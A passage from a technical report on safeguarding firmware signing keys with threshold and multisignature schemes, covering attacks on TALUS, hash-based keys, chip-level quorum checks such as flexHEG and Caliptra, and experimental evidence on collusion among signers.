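The counts depend on what one includes. Kao and Chang give Mithril three rounds, while Kao's other paper gives it six.

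The trust assumptions can undermine the quorum. A 3-of-5 group just meets TALUS's 2m − 1 condition, but a threshold of four would need two more participants. If the signers run Kao's scheme themselves and only three take part, it tolerates only one dishonest signer, although a 3-of-5 rule is supposed to withstand two. An enclave creates the same weakness as a hardware module because anyone who can read its memory during signing can calculate the whole key, as Kao and Chang acknowledge.

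Computing time is not a problem. Kao's scheme took 5.8 milliseconds to produce a 3-of-5 signature with an enclave, 21.5 milliseconds when the signers ran it themselves and 22.1 milliseconds with two servers. TALUS took about 1.5 milliseconds with an enclave and three signers, not counting network delays. The number of rounds matters far more for a firmware group that keeps its machines offline and carries messages on memory sticks. Quorus needs too many rounds to be workable there, and a failed attempt with Kao's scheme would mean starting again. The two-server version of Kao's scheme seems the most practical for human approvers, because each signer prepares nonces in advance and then has a window of, say, five minutes to respond.

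Some other threshold schemes are easier to run but produce a different kind of signature. Ringtail, for example, needs only two rounds, but its signatures are about 13 kilobytes instead of 3.3. A chipmaker writes its own boot code, so it could build a Ringtail verifier into a new chip, but the chip wouldn't comply with CNSA 2.0.

### How researchers broke TALUS

*Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, July 2026) showed that anyone who watched a group create its key could calculate every share. The participants published the public matrix A multiplied by their secrets, as a commitment that others could check. The same idea is safe on an elliptic curve, where nobody can work backwards from the result, but in ML-DSA ordinary algebra recovers the secrets unless small errors are added. Niot co-designed Mithril, a competing scheme, but Kao and Chang removed the published values from their revised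 TALUS design.

Five weeks later, *A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4* (Jo, 2026) described another attack. Suppose two of five signers are dishonest and control the coordinator. They sign one file with an honest third signer and another file with a different honest signer, using the same prepared nonce both times. The two responses are y + c₀·s₁ and y + c₁·s₁. Subtracting one from the other removes y and reveals s₁. Neither honest signer has used the nonce twice, so neither notices the reuse. Kao and Chang now tie each nonce to one group of signers.

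The original test on s₂ also hid s₂, so skipping it makes every signature reveal a little about s₂. Kao and Chang limit this leak by requiring a new key after about 16,000 signatures, but part of their argument that this is safe relies on a model rather than a proof. They also prove that any compatible scheme exposes the key after about a billion signatures if it reveals a nonce made by adding several signers' random numbers. The sum tends towards the middle of its range, like the total of several dice, and the responses shift slightly with the secret. This limit seems to apply to Kao's own Shamir nonce scheme, which also adds up the nonce from several contributions.

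A firmware root key that signs 100 times a year would take 160 years to reach the lower limit, while the licensing design, at two billion signatures a day, would reach it in under a second.

The attacks are still a good reason not to rely on TALUS yet. But a chipmaker can put off choosing a design, because all four work with an ordinary ML-DSA public key. It could keep the private key in a hardware module now and have a dealer split it once one of the designs has survived a few years of scrutiny. That would carry the usual risks of splitting an existing key, and the module would have to allow the key to be exported.

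### Hash-based keys that sign only once

LMS and XMSS use hash functions instead of lattices. The simplest hash-based signature signs one bit. The signer generates two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hash of each. To sign a 0, the signer reveals the secret for 0, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. Signing a file's 256-bit hash takes 256 such pairs.

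The signer can safely use these secrets for only one file. Suppose the hash has four bits, and the signer signs 0110 and then 0101 with the same key. The attacker then has both secrets for the last two positions and can also sign 0100 and 0111. With 256 bits and two signatures, the attacker would still have to match about half the positions by luck, but each further reuse roughly halves the number of positions left to match. LMS and XMSS use a more compact encoding, in which reuse can be even more dangerous.

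To sign more than one file, the signer creates thousands of one-time keys, hashes their public halves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. That hash is the public key on the chip. Each signature includes the few intermediate hashes that connect its one-time key to the public key. A tree with 15 levels of pairing has 32,768 one-time keys, enough to sign firmware 100 times a year for three centuries. But an insider who can operate the module could exhaust them by signing meaningless files.

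Cryptographers call these schemes stateful because the signer has to keep track of which one-time keys it has used. This makes ordinary backups dangerous. If a company backs up its module after 500 signatures, makes ten more, and then loses the module, the restored copy will start again at number 501 and reuse ten keys.

NIST's standard for these schemes, SP 800-208, addresses this risk by requiring that signing happen inside a hardware module that never releases the private key. The quorum of smart cards described earlier still works, but nobody can copy the key to a second module. As a workaround, one module's tree could sign the roots of other modules' trees, which would let several modules serve one public key without sharing a secret, but CNSA 2.0 rules this out by allowing only single trees.

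A chipmaker that follows both sets of rules therefore has to use a different key as the backup. It can create separate keys in modules at two or three sites and have the chip accept any of those keys, using spare slots like Caliptra's. If a fire destroys one module, another can sign the next release. A thief needs control of only one module, so each needs an equally strong quorum.

### Sharing a hash-based key

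Signing with LMS only reveals secrets the signer already has and requires no test on hidden values, so the secrets are easy to split. John Kelsey, Nathalie Lang and Stefan Lucks designed a scheme in which a trusted dealer splits the secrets for LMS and XMSS. Suppose one of the secrets is 1011, and three signers hold the random strings 0110, 1100 and 0011. The dealer combines all four with XOR and publishes the result, 0010. When the three signers approve a file that requires this secret, they release their strings, and anyone can combine them with the published value to get 1011. Each signer can generate their strings from one short seed, but the published values for a whole tree can take up gigabytes.

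Keeping track of which one-time keys have been used is harder. Any two groups of three from five signers share at least one member, who should remember which keys have been used. If that member is dishonest, they can sign one file with two colleagues and a different file with the other two, using the same one-time key. This resembles Jo's attack on TALUS and has a similar remedy. The dealer can give each of the ten possible groups its own set of one-time keys, about 3,276 each in the tree above. At least one honest member then has to approve every use, but that member's computer must keep its record of used keys even after someone restores it from a backup.

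A dealer who sends out shares of an LMS key also appears to break the SP 800-208 rule that the private key stays in its module. NIST would probably have to change or reinterpret the rule before a chipmaker could claim compliance while using a shared LMS key. NIST is at least considering threshold hash-based signatures. Its current collection of threshold proposals includes Haystack, from a team of three, and TALH, from a single developer.

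### NIST's call for threshold schemes

NIST is collecting these proposals through the *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), which it finalised in January 2026. A proposal for splitting one of NIST's own signature schemes must produce signatures that existing verifiers accept. Teams must first submit a short preview and give a talk. According to NIST, teams submitted 60 previews over three rounds, with 26 in the first, 10 in the second and 24 in the third. The third round ended with talks in October. The previews include Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. The Mithril and TALUS teams reported that patents or pending patents may apply to their schemes.

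Next, each team has to submit a full package with a specification, open-source code, test results and details of any patents. NIST said it would confirm the deadlines only after the October talks. Outside experts will then examine the packages, and NIST will write a report that may recommend what to do next. The call doesn't commit NIST to producing a standard, so a chipmaker that needs a certified way to split its key may wait years.

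### The lattice findings of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results found by one of its AI models. The most important result is a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, the kind that ML-DSA relies on. As these lattices grow in a certain way, the computation needed for the attack increases much more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

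CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the attack is nowhere near breaking ML-DSA. Against the smallest version, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and cryptographers usually consider 2¹²⁸ out of reach. The attack's advantage comes from larger components, but the stronger versions of ML-DSA add components instead of enlarging them. The panel expects the attack to improve, but nobody knows whether the improvements will matter for the real standards. Anthropic said the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

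On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports a joint statement in which Anthropic and OpenAI said the NSA's 2 December warning referred to separate weaknesses, which their researchers had also discovered.

CIRG advises organisations to choose the highest security level they can, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. A chipmaker can easily choose ML-DSA-87, but can't replace a scheme in the permanent boot code of a chip it has already sold. Combining schemes is therefore the most useful advice for a key fixed in silicon. Pairing ML-DSA with ECDSA would help against an attack on lattices that runs on ordinary computers, but not against an improved version of Anthropic's attack, because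 a quantum computer large enough to run it could almost certainly break ECDSA too.

LMS is a better scheme to pair with ML-DSA because it doesn't depend on lattices, and no known quantum attack seriously weakens its hash functions. If the chip required both signatures, the chipmaker could keep the LMS key in a module with a card quorum and eventually split the ML-DSA key among signers at several sites. A thief would have to get past both safeguards, but losing either key would stop all further updates.

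## Chips that check several signatures themselves

With a multisignature check, each signer has a complete private key and the chip counts the signatures, so nobody needs to split an ML-DSA key. But the chipmaker must build the check into the chip and protect the list of keys for as long as the chip is in use.

### How a chip counts signatures

One proposal that depends on this kind of check is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A security processor attached to an AI chip would enforce rules about how the chip is used, and would accept new rules only if enough of the listed parties approved them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical volume of the proposal, give pseudocode for the check. It takes the firmware, a set of signatures labelled with the signers' names, the list of authorised signers and their public keys, and the number of signatures required.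 It then works like this:

1. Hash the firmware.
2. Take the next signature, and skip it if the name on it isn't on the list.
3. Skip it if the same signer has already supplied a valid signature.
4. Verify the signature with that signer's public key. If it is valid, add the signer to the set of approvers.
5. Accept the update as soon as the set has m members. If the signatures run out first, reject it.

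Suppose the list has Alice, Bob, Carol, Dan and Erin, and m is 3. An update arrives with two signatures from Alice and one each from Frank, Bob and Dan, but Bob signed an earlier version of the file. The chip counts Alice once, skips Frank, rejects Bob's signature because it doesn't match the file, and counts Dan. That makes two signers, so the chip rejects the update.

Without the duplicate check, Alice could approve an update alone by signing it three times. Comparing the signatures wouldn't expose this, because ML-DSA normally uses a fresh random nonce, so one key can produce many different signatures on the same file.

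The pseudocode detects duplicates by name, so if the factory listed one public key under two names, its holder would count as two signers. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for software updates, avoids this by using a hash of each key as its identifier and requiring the receiving device to recompute the hash. A device cannot detect whether one person holds two different keys, so the chipmaker has to check for this before it finalises the list.

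The required number of signatures needs protection too. NVD's *CVE-2026-23992 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a TUF library that accepted a threshold of 0. Anyone who could change that setting could switch off signature checking. A chip's boot code should therefore have a built-in minimum. It should also limit how many signatures it tries, since the pseudocode would let an attacker keep a chip busy with thousands of invalid ones.

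An attacker with physical access to the chip could target its count of valid signatures. If a well-timed voltage glitch makes the chip skip the final comparison, requiring three signatures protects it no better than requiring one. Caliptra's function for verifying ML-DSA signatures returns one of two 32-bit values that differ in every bit, presumably so that a small disturbance can't turn a failure into a success. A chipmaker could protect the count in a similar way.

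### Changing the rules and the signers

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for more powerful updates. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, such as four of five signers, while changing a setting within an agreed range might take only three. The chip itself has to work out the type of update from the signed contents and check that the new setting is within the range. If it relied on an unsigned label, three signers could pass off a new system as a change of settings.

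An update can also change the list of signers or the number required. Such updates are necessary because people leave and lose keys, but they are also the most dangerous kind. If three of the five can change the list, they can remove the other two and lower the requirement to one.

TUF handles this by dividing authority among several roles, each with its own keys and threshold. The root role sets which keys the other roles may use, and its own keys should stay offline. The targets role approves the files that devices install. An automated server holds the timestamp role and regularly signs a statement of what is current, so that a device can detect withheld updates. An attacker who steals the timestamp key still can't approve a file. A chipmaker could copy this arrangement by requiring four of five signers to change the list and three of five to release firmware, and having a server announce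 the latest version.

A new TUF root list needs signatures from a quorum of the old signers and a quorum of the new ones. If the first list requires two signatures and the second requires three, the second list needs at least two signatures from signers on the first list and at least three from signers on the second. A device that has missed several changes downloads the lists it missed in order and checks each against the one before. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, used TUF to set up its public root in 2021, with five keyholders and a threshold of three.

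A signer who appears on both lists counts towards both quorums. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three continuing signers can therefore replace another signer without the newcomer signing anything, so the group should test the newcomer's key separately.

Retired keys also remain dangerous to chips that were switched off when the list changed. A chip that left the factory with the first list and spent three years in a warehouse will accept any second list that a quorum of the first signers approves, including one forged last week with their old keys. So retired signers have to destroy their keys, just as holders of a threshold key must destroy their old shares after a refresh.

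A chip's owner might prefer the old rules and not install the update. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would use licences that specify a minimum software version. The chip would stop working if its software were older than that or if it had run for too long without a new licence. With three-month licences, an owner could put off an update for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but make more work for operators, although a one-way data link could deliver them without letting information out of the data centre. The chip would also need a secure clock. If it counted processor cycles instead, an owner could leave chips idle and save up their allowance.

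In *flexHEG*, a talk on what such hardware should do, Davidad wants rules that can change as often as every ten minutes in an emergency, and "a quorum to change the quorum". At that speed, machines would probably have to do most of the signing. Davidad also wants updates that permanently rule out certain future policies, which could reassure owners if the signers were foreign governments. Petrie and Aarne discuss one such commitment, a fallback set of rules that would slow the chip down but that nobody could revoke. Its main drawback is that the signers couldn't fix a security flaw in the fallback software without the owner's cooperation.

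### Advantages over a threshold signature

Threshold signers have to run a joint protocol, but with a multisignature check, each signer can sign alone, at any time, using an ordinary hardware module. If one signer's machine fails, another signer can sign instead, and the signatures already collected remain valid. The signers also never exchange the kind of messages that let one THORChain participant steal the whole key.

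The signers don't have to use the same algorithm. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, part of the documentation for an open-source security chip, describes boot code that supports a combination of ECDSA and SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme that doesn't require the signer to track used keys. A 3-of-5 group could use three algorithms, with two signers using ML-DSA, two using LMS and one using SLH-DSA. Someone who learned to forge ML-DSA signatures could then forge only two of the three required signatures, but could forge all three if a third signer used ML-DSA. The list has to fix the algorithm for each key so that an attacker can't choose a weaker one.

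This arrangement also makes hash-based keys much easier for a group to use. Each LMS signer has a separate set of one-time keys and tracks only that set, so two groups of signers can't accidentally use the same key.

The signatures also show whose keys approved each update, while a finished threshold signature shows only that some quorum approved it. But this record covers only the updates that people can see. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves that its signer approved an update, but proving that a signer did not approve one would probably require evidence from every device that contains the signer's key. A signer could secretly approve a second version for a few particular chips, and nobody else would know until a copy turned up.

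### What a 3-of-5 check costs with ML-DSA-87

The CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra boot code specification lists an ML-DSA-87 public key at 2,592 bytes and a signature at 4,627 bytes. The hash of a key takes 48 bytes. The chip can store a single hash of the whole list of signers, and each firmware release can supply the rest. The list can contain either full keys or their hashes. If it contains hashes, the release has to include full keys only for the three people who signed.

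| Design | Stored in fuses | List of signers | Keys used | Signatures | Total in each release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key, whether whole or split by a threshold scheme | 48 bytes | None | 2,592 | 4,627 | 7,219 bytes |
| 3-of-5, list of hashes | 48 bytes | 240 | 7,776 | 13,881 | 21,897 bytes |
| 3-of-5, list of full keys | 48 bytes | 12,960 | Already in the list | 13,881 | 26,841 bytes |

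The list of hashes is the better choice and takes about three times as much space as a single key and signature. The same check would take only 816 bytes with the version of ECDSA that Caliptra uses. Replacing one of the three ML-DSA signatures with an LMS signature would reduce the total to 16,346 bytes, because an LMS key and signature together take only 1,668 bytes.

These are small numbers for a data-centre chip, but boot code runs before most of the chip's memory is available. In one of its modes, Caliptra receives firmware through a 256-kilobyte buffer. The 3-of-5 data would fill about 8% of that, compared with 3% for a single signature. The chip also has to verify three signatures instead of one each time it checks its firmware. Caliptra skips this check after a warm reset, which leaves the verified firmware in memory, and a multisignature chip could do the same.

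A bigger drawback is that the check has to be in the chip's permanent boot code. If a chipmaker has already sold chips that check one signature, it can add a 3-of-5 check to the next piece of software in the boot sequence, but whoever controls the original key can replace that software and remove the check. For those chips, the chipmaker has to protect the single key with a hardware module or a threshold scheme.

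### Caliptra's two signers

Caliptra requires the vendor and the owner to sign the same short header, which contains the hash of a table of the firmware components' hashes. Each party signs with two algorithms, ECDSA and either LMS or ML-DSA, so the boot code verifies four signatures. It rejects the firmware if any is invalid.

According to CHIPS Alliance, the manufacturer signs to vouch that the firmware is genuine, and the owner signs to make sure that only authorised updates reach the device. Either one can block an update, so an owner could refuse a security fix indefinitely.

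The vendor can list up to four ECDSA keys, but the firmware specifies one of them and the boot code checks only that key. The list therefore doesn't enforce a quorum, and a thief needs to steal only one key that the vendor hasn't revoked. A vendor that wants three employees to approve each release still has to enforce this before the signature reaches the chip.

The same keys also control firmware for other parts of the chip. According to CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest*, the vendor and owner use their Caliptra keys to endorse a second set of keys, which sign the list of approved firmware for those parts. A quorum that guards the Caliptra keys can therefore meet less often, but anyone who controls the second set can approve firmware for the other parts without the quorum.

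A 2-of-2 rule also needs a way to replace a party that sells the chip or loses its key. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, either the chip's creator or its current owner can endorse a new owner's keys. This helps an owner who has lost a key, but a dishonest creator might be able to install a new owner and then supply both signatures.

### A small bootloader and its limits

The multisignature check already works on much simpler chips. *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority*, a 2026 conference talk by Tolkachev, presents an open-source bootloader that runs an m-of-n check on an STM32F4, a common general-purpose microcontroller. The Specter-DIY Bitcoin wallet uses this bootloader.

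According to its documentation, Specter-DIY has vendor keys, which can approve both the bootloader and the main firmware, and maintainer keys, which can approve only the main firmware. Updates arrive on a memory card, and the bootloader copies each one into the chip's internal memory before checking it, so nobody can swap the file between the check and the installation. An AI chip needs the same precaution if it receives firmware from a host computer that an attacker might control.

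The project changes its list of signers by releasing a new bootloader, as it did with version 1.10.3, which removed one signer and added another. Specter-DIY's *Mandatory upgrade* warned that devices that skipped this version would reject all later ones with the message "Not enough signatures", and that their owners would have to connect a cable and reinstall the software. This is manageable for a hobbyist with one device but would be a serious problem for a chipmaker with thousands of chips in storage. TUF's chain of lists lets a device catch up automatically, as long as somebody keeps every old list available.

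In answer to a question after the talk, Tolkachev acknowledged that nothing in the STM32F4's hardware would stop firmware approved by two maintainers from overwriting the bootloader and its keys. Malicious firmware with enough privileges could turn off the memory's write protection and replace the code that checks signatures. The maintainers therefore have the vendor's powers in practice, although their keys can't officially approve a bootloader. Tolkachev had assumed that the two groups would cooperate, and intended the quorum to protect against a single stolen key or a single rogue maintainer.

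That assumption would be risky for an AI chip whose signers include rival companies or governments. Firmware can't overwrite boot code built into the silicon, but a replaceable list of signers has to be stored somewhere the chip can write to. Before starting the firmware, the boot code would have to lock that memory until the next restart. Caliptra already does this with several values, including the hash of the owner's key. Without such a lock, three signers who can approve ordinary firmware can also rewrite the list, even if the rules require four signers to change it.

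## Collusion: what dishonest signers gain and whether they can be identified

A 3-of-5 rule won't stop three signers who agree to approve a malicious file, because they are the quorum. Where the chipmaker enforces the rule determines what they can do afterwards and whether anyone can identify them.

### What three conspirators walk away with

Suppose three of a chipmaker's five signers want to put a back door into its firmware. If they hold bare key shares on ordinary computers, they can combine their shares into the whole private key. Any one of them can then sign alone for as long as chips trust the key, even after leaving the company or after the group refreshes its shares. The other two signers' machines take no part, so they record nothing. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever handed out the shares can't detect the collusion,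 let alone prove it, without access to the holders' private messages.

Cautious colluding signers might prefer not to rebuild the key, since each of them would then have a copy they could sell. They could instead run the ordinary signing protocol among themselves, with their own coordinator, and sign only the file they want, which nobody else would notice either.

Three colluding people with operator cards for a hardware security module gain less than threshold signers who pool their shares to reconstruct the key. They have to reach the module, unlock the key and sign before somebody locks it again. They could sign a hundred images in one evening, and those signatures would stay valid, but they would have to write all the malicious firmware beforehand. A version counter like Caliptra's might later make chips reject the images, unless the conspirators had given them high version numbers. If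 the module lets them export the key or clone it to a module of their own, they gain as much as the threshold signers.

Under purely procedural control, the number of conspirators needed depends more on the duty rota than on m. Two people on duty may be enough if they can also get around the cameras and the log, or if they expect nobody to check the recordings or the log. If the key is a file on the signing computer, they can copy it and sign elsewhere without returning.

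With a multisignature check, the three conspirators have no common key to steal. They can share their private keys so that one person signs for all three, but each malicious file still carries the same three names, and they can't make it look as though the other two signers approved it. An employer or prosecutor can use those names, but the two honest signers are too few to remove the conspirators from the chip's list, so the chip will keep accepting their signatures.

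| Control | What the conspirators obtain | What ends the misuse | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure, key stored as a file | A copy of the key | Chips stop trusting the key | Door records, video and log, if intact |
| Hardware module with a card quorum | Signatures made while the key is unlocked | Loss of access to the module or cards | Module and room logs |
| Threshold signature, bare shares | The whole key | Chips stop trusting the key | None |
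| Threshold signature, shares inside modules | One signature per joint session | Any conspirator drops out and nobody replaces them | Logs of the conspirators' own modules |
| Multisignature check | Signatures under their own names | A new list of signers, or loss of their keys | Three named signatures on every file |

### Keeping the shares inside modules

A chipmaker can make threshold signing much safer against collusion by giving each signer a hardware module that computes the signer's response internally and never releases the key share. Conspirators then have to cooperate on every file they sign. If one of them has second thoughts, retires or loses access to the module, the others need a new recruit. Each module could also record its signing sessions on a counter its owner can't reset, and an auditor could compare the counts with the company's published releases.

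This works only if the module itself does the signing computation on the share. If a module or cloud service stores the share but sends it to an ordinary computer for each signature, the share's holder can copy it from that computer's memory.

Any quorum can move the key to a new group, so three conspirators could name three of their own laptops as the new members and rebuild the key from the new shares. To prevent this, the modules would have to send key material only to other approved modules, and whoever controls the list of approved modules would also have to be monitored. Backups of the shares need the same restriction.

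### Two officials and a bribe

All these controls depend on m dishonest people being hard to find. If one signer in three would take a bribe and each decided independently, all three members of a group would accept only one time in 27. But people who have to act together influence one another, and economists have tested what happens when a briber needs two officials instead of one.

In Schikora (2011), *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, 192 participants at the University of Munich played a bribery game, with instructions that never mentioned corruption. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour, which gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to a medical charity. In any single round, the official earned the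 most by keeping the money and doing nothing. But the same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who cheated a briber could expect smaller bribes later.

In half the sessions, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the corrupt deal failed, so either official could veto it.

Lone officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If two officials had decided independently and each agreed 25% of the time, they would have completed only about 6%. Bribers had to offer only about 30% more on average when the officials split the money.

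The veto had surprisingly little effect. When two officials initially disagreed about whether to do the favour, the deal still went through 73% of the time in the full-bribe version and 53% in the split-bribe version. Over half of the statements in their messages were about how to keep the bribes coming, and only about 12% mentioned the harm to others. Pairs also rewarded large bribes more reliably than lone officials did, which encouraged bribers to keep paying. Communication may not be essential to this collusion. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student seminar paper, found that letting two bribe-takers communicate had no significant effect.

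Adding a second person on the briber's side had a different effect. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) found that it made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. This is of little use to a chipmaker, whose signers would receive the bribes. It could matter somewhat more to a company worried that its own sales staff might bribe a foreign signer.

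### Lying in pairs

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, gave pairs of people a chance to profit from lying together, with no briber involved. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported the result. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number of euros; otherwise, neither earned anything. Honest pairs would match in one round out of six, or 16.7%.

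The 20 pairs in the main version played 20 rounds each and reported matches 81.5% of the time. Another 36 people played both roles alone and reported matches 55% of the time. In half the pairs, the second player reported a match in every round. This happened in all five pairs where the first player reported only sixes, and in five of the other 15.

Lying fell when the players' interests diverged. When the second player earned a fixed €1 per round, the pair reported matches in about 42% of rounds. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect. Another experiment with 236 people in Britain reproduced the main difference, and doubling the stakes didn't increase the lying.

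A chipmaker could apply this by not tying the second signer's bonus to shipping a release on time. An outside briber can easily undo this, though, by paying both signers.

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, combined 123 versions of such experiments, with 10,923 participants. They scored each group from 0% for honest reporting to 100% for the most profitable lie possible, and the average was about 36%. That average says little by itself because the experiments differed so much. In a critique of a different meta-analysis of lying, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023), in *Meaningless Means #3*, argue that averaging across such experiments often produces a meaningless number. The comparisons are more useful:

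- Groups lied less when the lie hurt a third party, by about 17 percentage points.
- Groups of three lied about as much as groups of two.
- In the repeated die-rolling game, 68% of second players lied in every round if the first player did, and 26% if the first player didn't.
- Equal pay made no significant difference overall, which weakens Weisel and Shalvi's result about diverging interests.

The second finding weakens the hope that a third signer will be the honest one. But the researchers had few larger groups to examine, and groups of two and three may be too close in size to show an effect.

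### From student games to vetted staff

Signers differ from these participants in ways that should make them more honest. Many participants were students with no reason to fear punishment, and Leib and colleagues excluded experiments that punished lying. A signer who sells access to a firmware key risks prison. Lying was also much less common outside the laboratory, with a score of 13% versus 47% inside, although most of the outside studies still used laboratory games. Older groups lied slightly less, by half a percentage point per year of average age.

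Vetting may also help. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, Gross and De Dreu sorted participants beforehand by whether they tended to follow or break rules. Pairs of rule followers scored 16%, and pairs of rule breakers scored 41%. A background check is a different test, but the result suggests that choosing the right people can matter a lot.

On the other hand, laboratory experiments can't reproduce a bribe of several million dollars or a threat to a participant's family. Signers may also work together for years, so they have far more time than ten experimental rounds to learn whom they can trust with a corrupt proposal. Rotating the pairs, as NIST suggests, would interrupt this learning.

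The biggest gap is that participants in the Munich and die-rolling games couldn't report a partner. A signer who receives a corrupt proposal can go to the security office, so the person making it risks being reported each time they approach somebody new. The experiments therefore show that a veto is a poor safeguard when the person holding it shares the profits, but not how often vetted signers would collude. In Scientific American, Leib recommends acting on early signs of dishonesty and forgiving people who report wrongdoing they took part in. Forgiveness seems especially useful for signers, because it gives each conspirator a reason to fear that the others will report the scheme.

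### Why a threshold signature doesn't name its signers

Dishonest signers' fear of exposure also depends on whether a signature identifies the people who made it, and an ordinary threshold signature does not. In FROST, the response z = r + c·s combines the joint nonce r, the challenge c and the whole key s, but includes nothing that depends on which signers took part.

In the earlier example, signers 1 and 2 had nonces that added up to 12 and produced a response of 15. If signers 2 and 3 had signed instead, with nonces that also added up to 12, their weighted shares times the challenge would have been 13 and 7. These add up to 3 modulo 17, so the response would again have been 15. An investigator with the signature and all five shares couldn't tell which pair made it. With threshold RSA, every quorum produces the same signature on a given file.

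An honest coordinator can keep a list of who joined each session. If a signed file matches no session, the company knows something is wrong, but all five signers are equally under suspicion, along with anyone who might have hacked them.

### Accountable and privately accountable signatures

Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, distinguish private schemes like FROST from accountable ones. In an accountable scheme, the signature identifies everyone who took part, and no quorum can frame another. Their example is a bank that requires three of five executives to approve a transfer and wants to know which three approved a fraudulent one. The simplest accountable scheme is the multisignature check, and others compress the signatures to save space.

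An accountable scheme that protects signers from being framed cannot have a master key that any quorum could rebuild, because whoever rebuilt it could sign in the name of any other quorum. The scheme therefore also removes the conspirators' main gain under FROST, which is the ability of one person to sign alone without being identified.

Publishing the names has drawbacks, since it tells kidnappers and foreign agencies whom to target. Boneh and Komlo propose a third type, in which the public learns nothing about the quorum but the holder of a secret tracing key can identify it. In outline, it works like this:

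1. The signers make an accountable signature on the file.
2. They or a coordinator encrypt that signature so that only the tracing key can open it.
3. They attach a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted text contains a valid signature from enough signers.
4. The chip checks the proof and never sees the names.

The scheme would become an ordinary accountable one if the tracing key became public, and permanently private if somebody destroyed the key. The trace also helps after a theft, because it shows which signers' keys the thief used. The trace doesn't distinguish a dishonest signer from one whose machine was hacked, so a signer can always claim to be a victim.

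The general version of this design is slow, but Boneh and Komlo also give practical versions based on Schnorr signatures. For five signers, one of these needs about 768 bytes per signature (assuming 32 bytes for each number and curve point), compared with 64 bytes for Ed25519. The larger size is not a problem, but the chip needs a special verifier in its boot code, and a quantum computer could break the Schnorr part. A chipmaker that can still change its boot code would probably do better with separate ML-DSA signatures, unless it has a strong reason to hide its signers.

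The holder of the tracing key also gains power over honest signers. A government with the key could secretly learn which foreign signers had approved a rule it disliked. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* notes that the original scheme places no limits on tracing, and adds hidden witnesses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, divide both the combining and the tracing so that neither depends on one trusted party. Boneh and Komlo themselves mention splitting the tracing key among several people, but the chipmaker would then need a second quorum to investigate the first.

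### Tracing people who sell their shares

Traceable secret sharing helps identify shareholders who sell the use of their shares. Suppose three of five shares are needed to recover a secret, and two shareholders who can't find a third conspirator sell a program that contains their shares and produces the secret for any buyer who adds one more. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan introduced schemes in 2021 that can trace such a sale. In the version by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024), an investigator who obtains the program feeds it chosen shares and identifies at least one seller from its outputs, without reading its code.

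According to Hoffmann's *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*, the first such scheme needed shares whose size grew with the square of the secret's size, and the 2024 constructions were the first practical ones. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) point out that these schemes still assumed that everyone had received a valid share. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) and, independently, Farràs and Guiot (2025) extended tracing to more complicated rules, such as a quorum that must include signers from at least two countries.

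For a signing key, the main limitation of tracing is that the investigator has to find the program. Three conspirators who already form a quorum have no need to sell one. Tracing would therefore deter an individual tempted to advertise a share online, but it does nothing to stop such a group.

### Making conspirators afraid of each other

Dziembowski and colleagues try to deter a full quorum from colluding by letting any conspirator betray the rest. Each shareholder makes a deposit. If a group illegally rebuilds the secret, at least one member gets evidence that a judge can check, and the judge confiscates the others' deposits. The judge can be a program on a blockchain.

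It is difficult to prove that someone leaked a share. If the dealer signed every share, Alice could use a copy of Bob's signed share to prove he had leaked it, but Bob could remove the signature before sending the share. The conspirators could also use multi-party computation to calculate the secret without showing one another their shares.

The scheme makes it impractical for colluding shareholders to recover the secret through multi-party computation, because recovery requires an enormous number of hash computations. One ordinary computer can do them quickly, but shareholders who don't trust each other would take far too long to do them jointly. Someone therefore has to do the work on their own machine, where they see enough to betray the others. Even a dishonest dealer working with all the other shareholders can't frame an honest shareholder.

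The 2024 scheme didn't cover conspirators who hand the job to a third party they all trust. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) extended it to cover this case. Both versions assume that no large group of shareholders trust one another completely. They also fail if one person secretly controls a full quorum of shares, because that person has no co-conspirators to betray.

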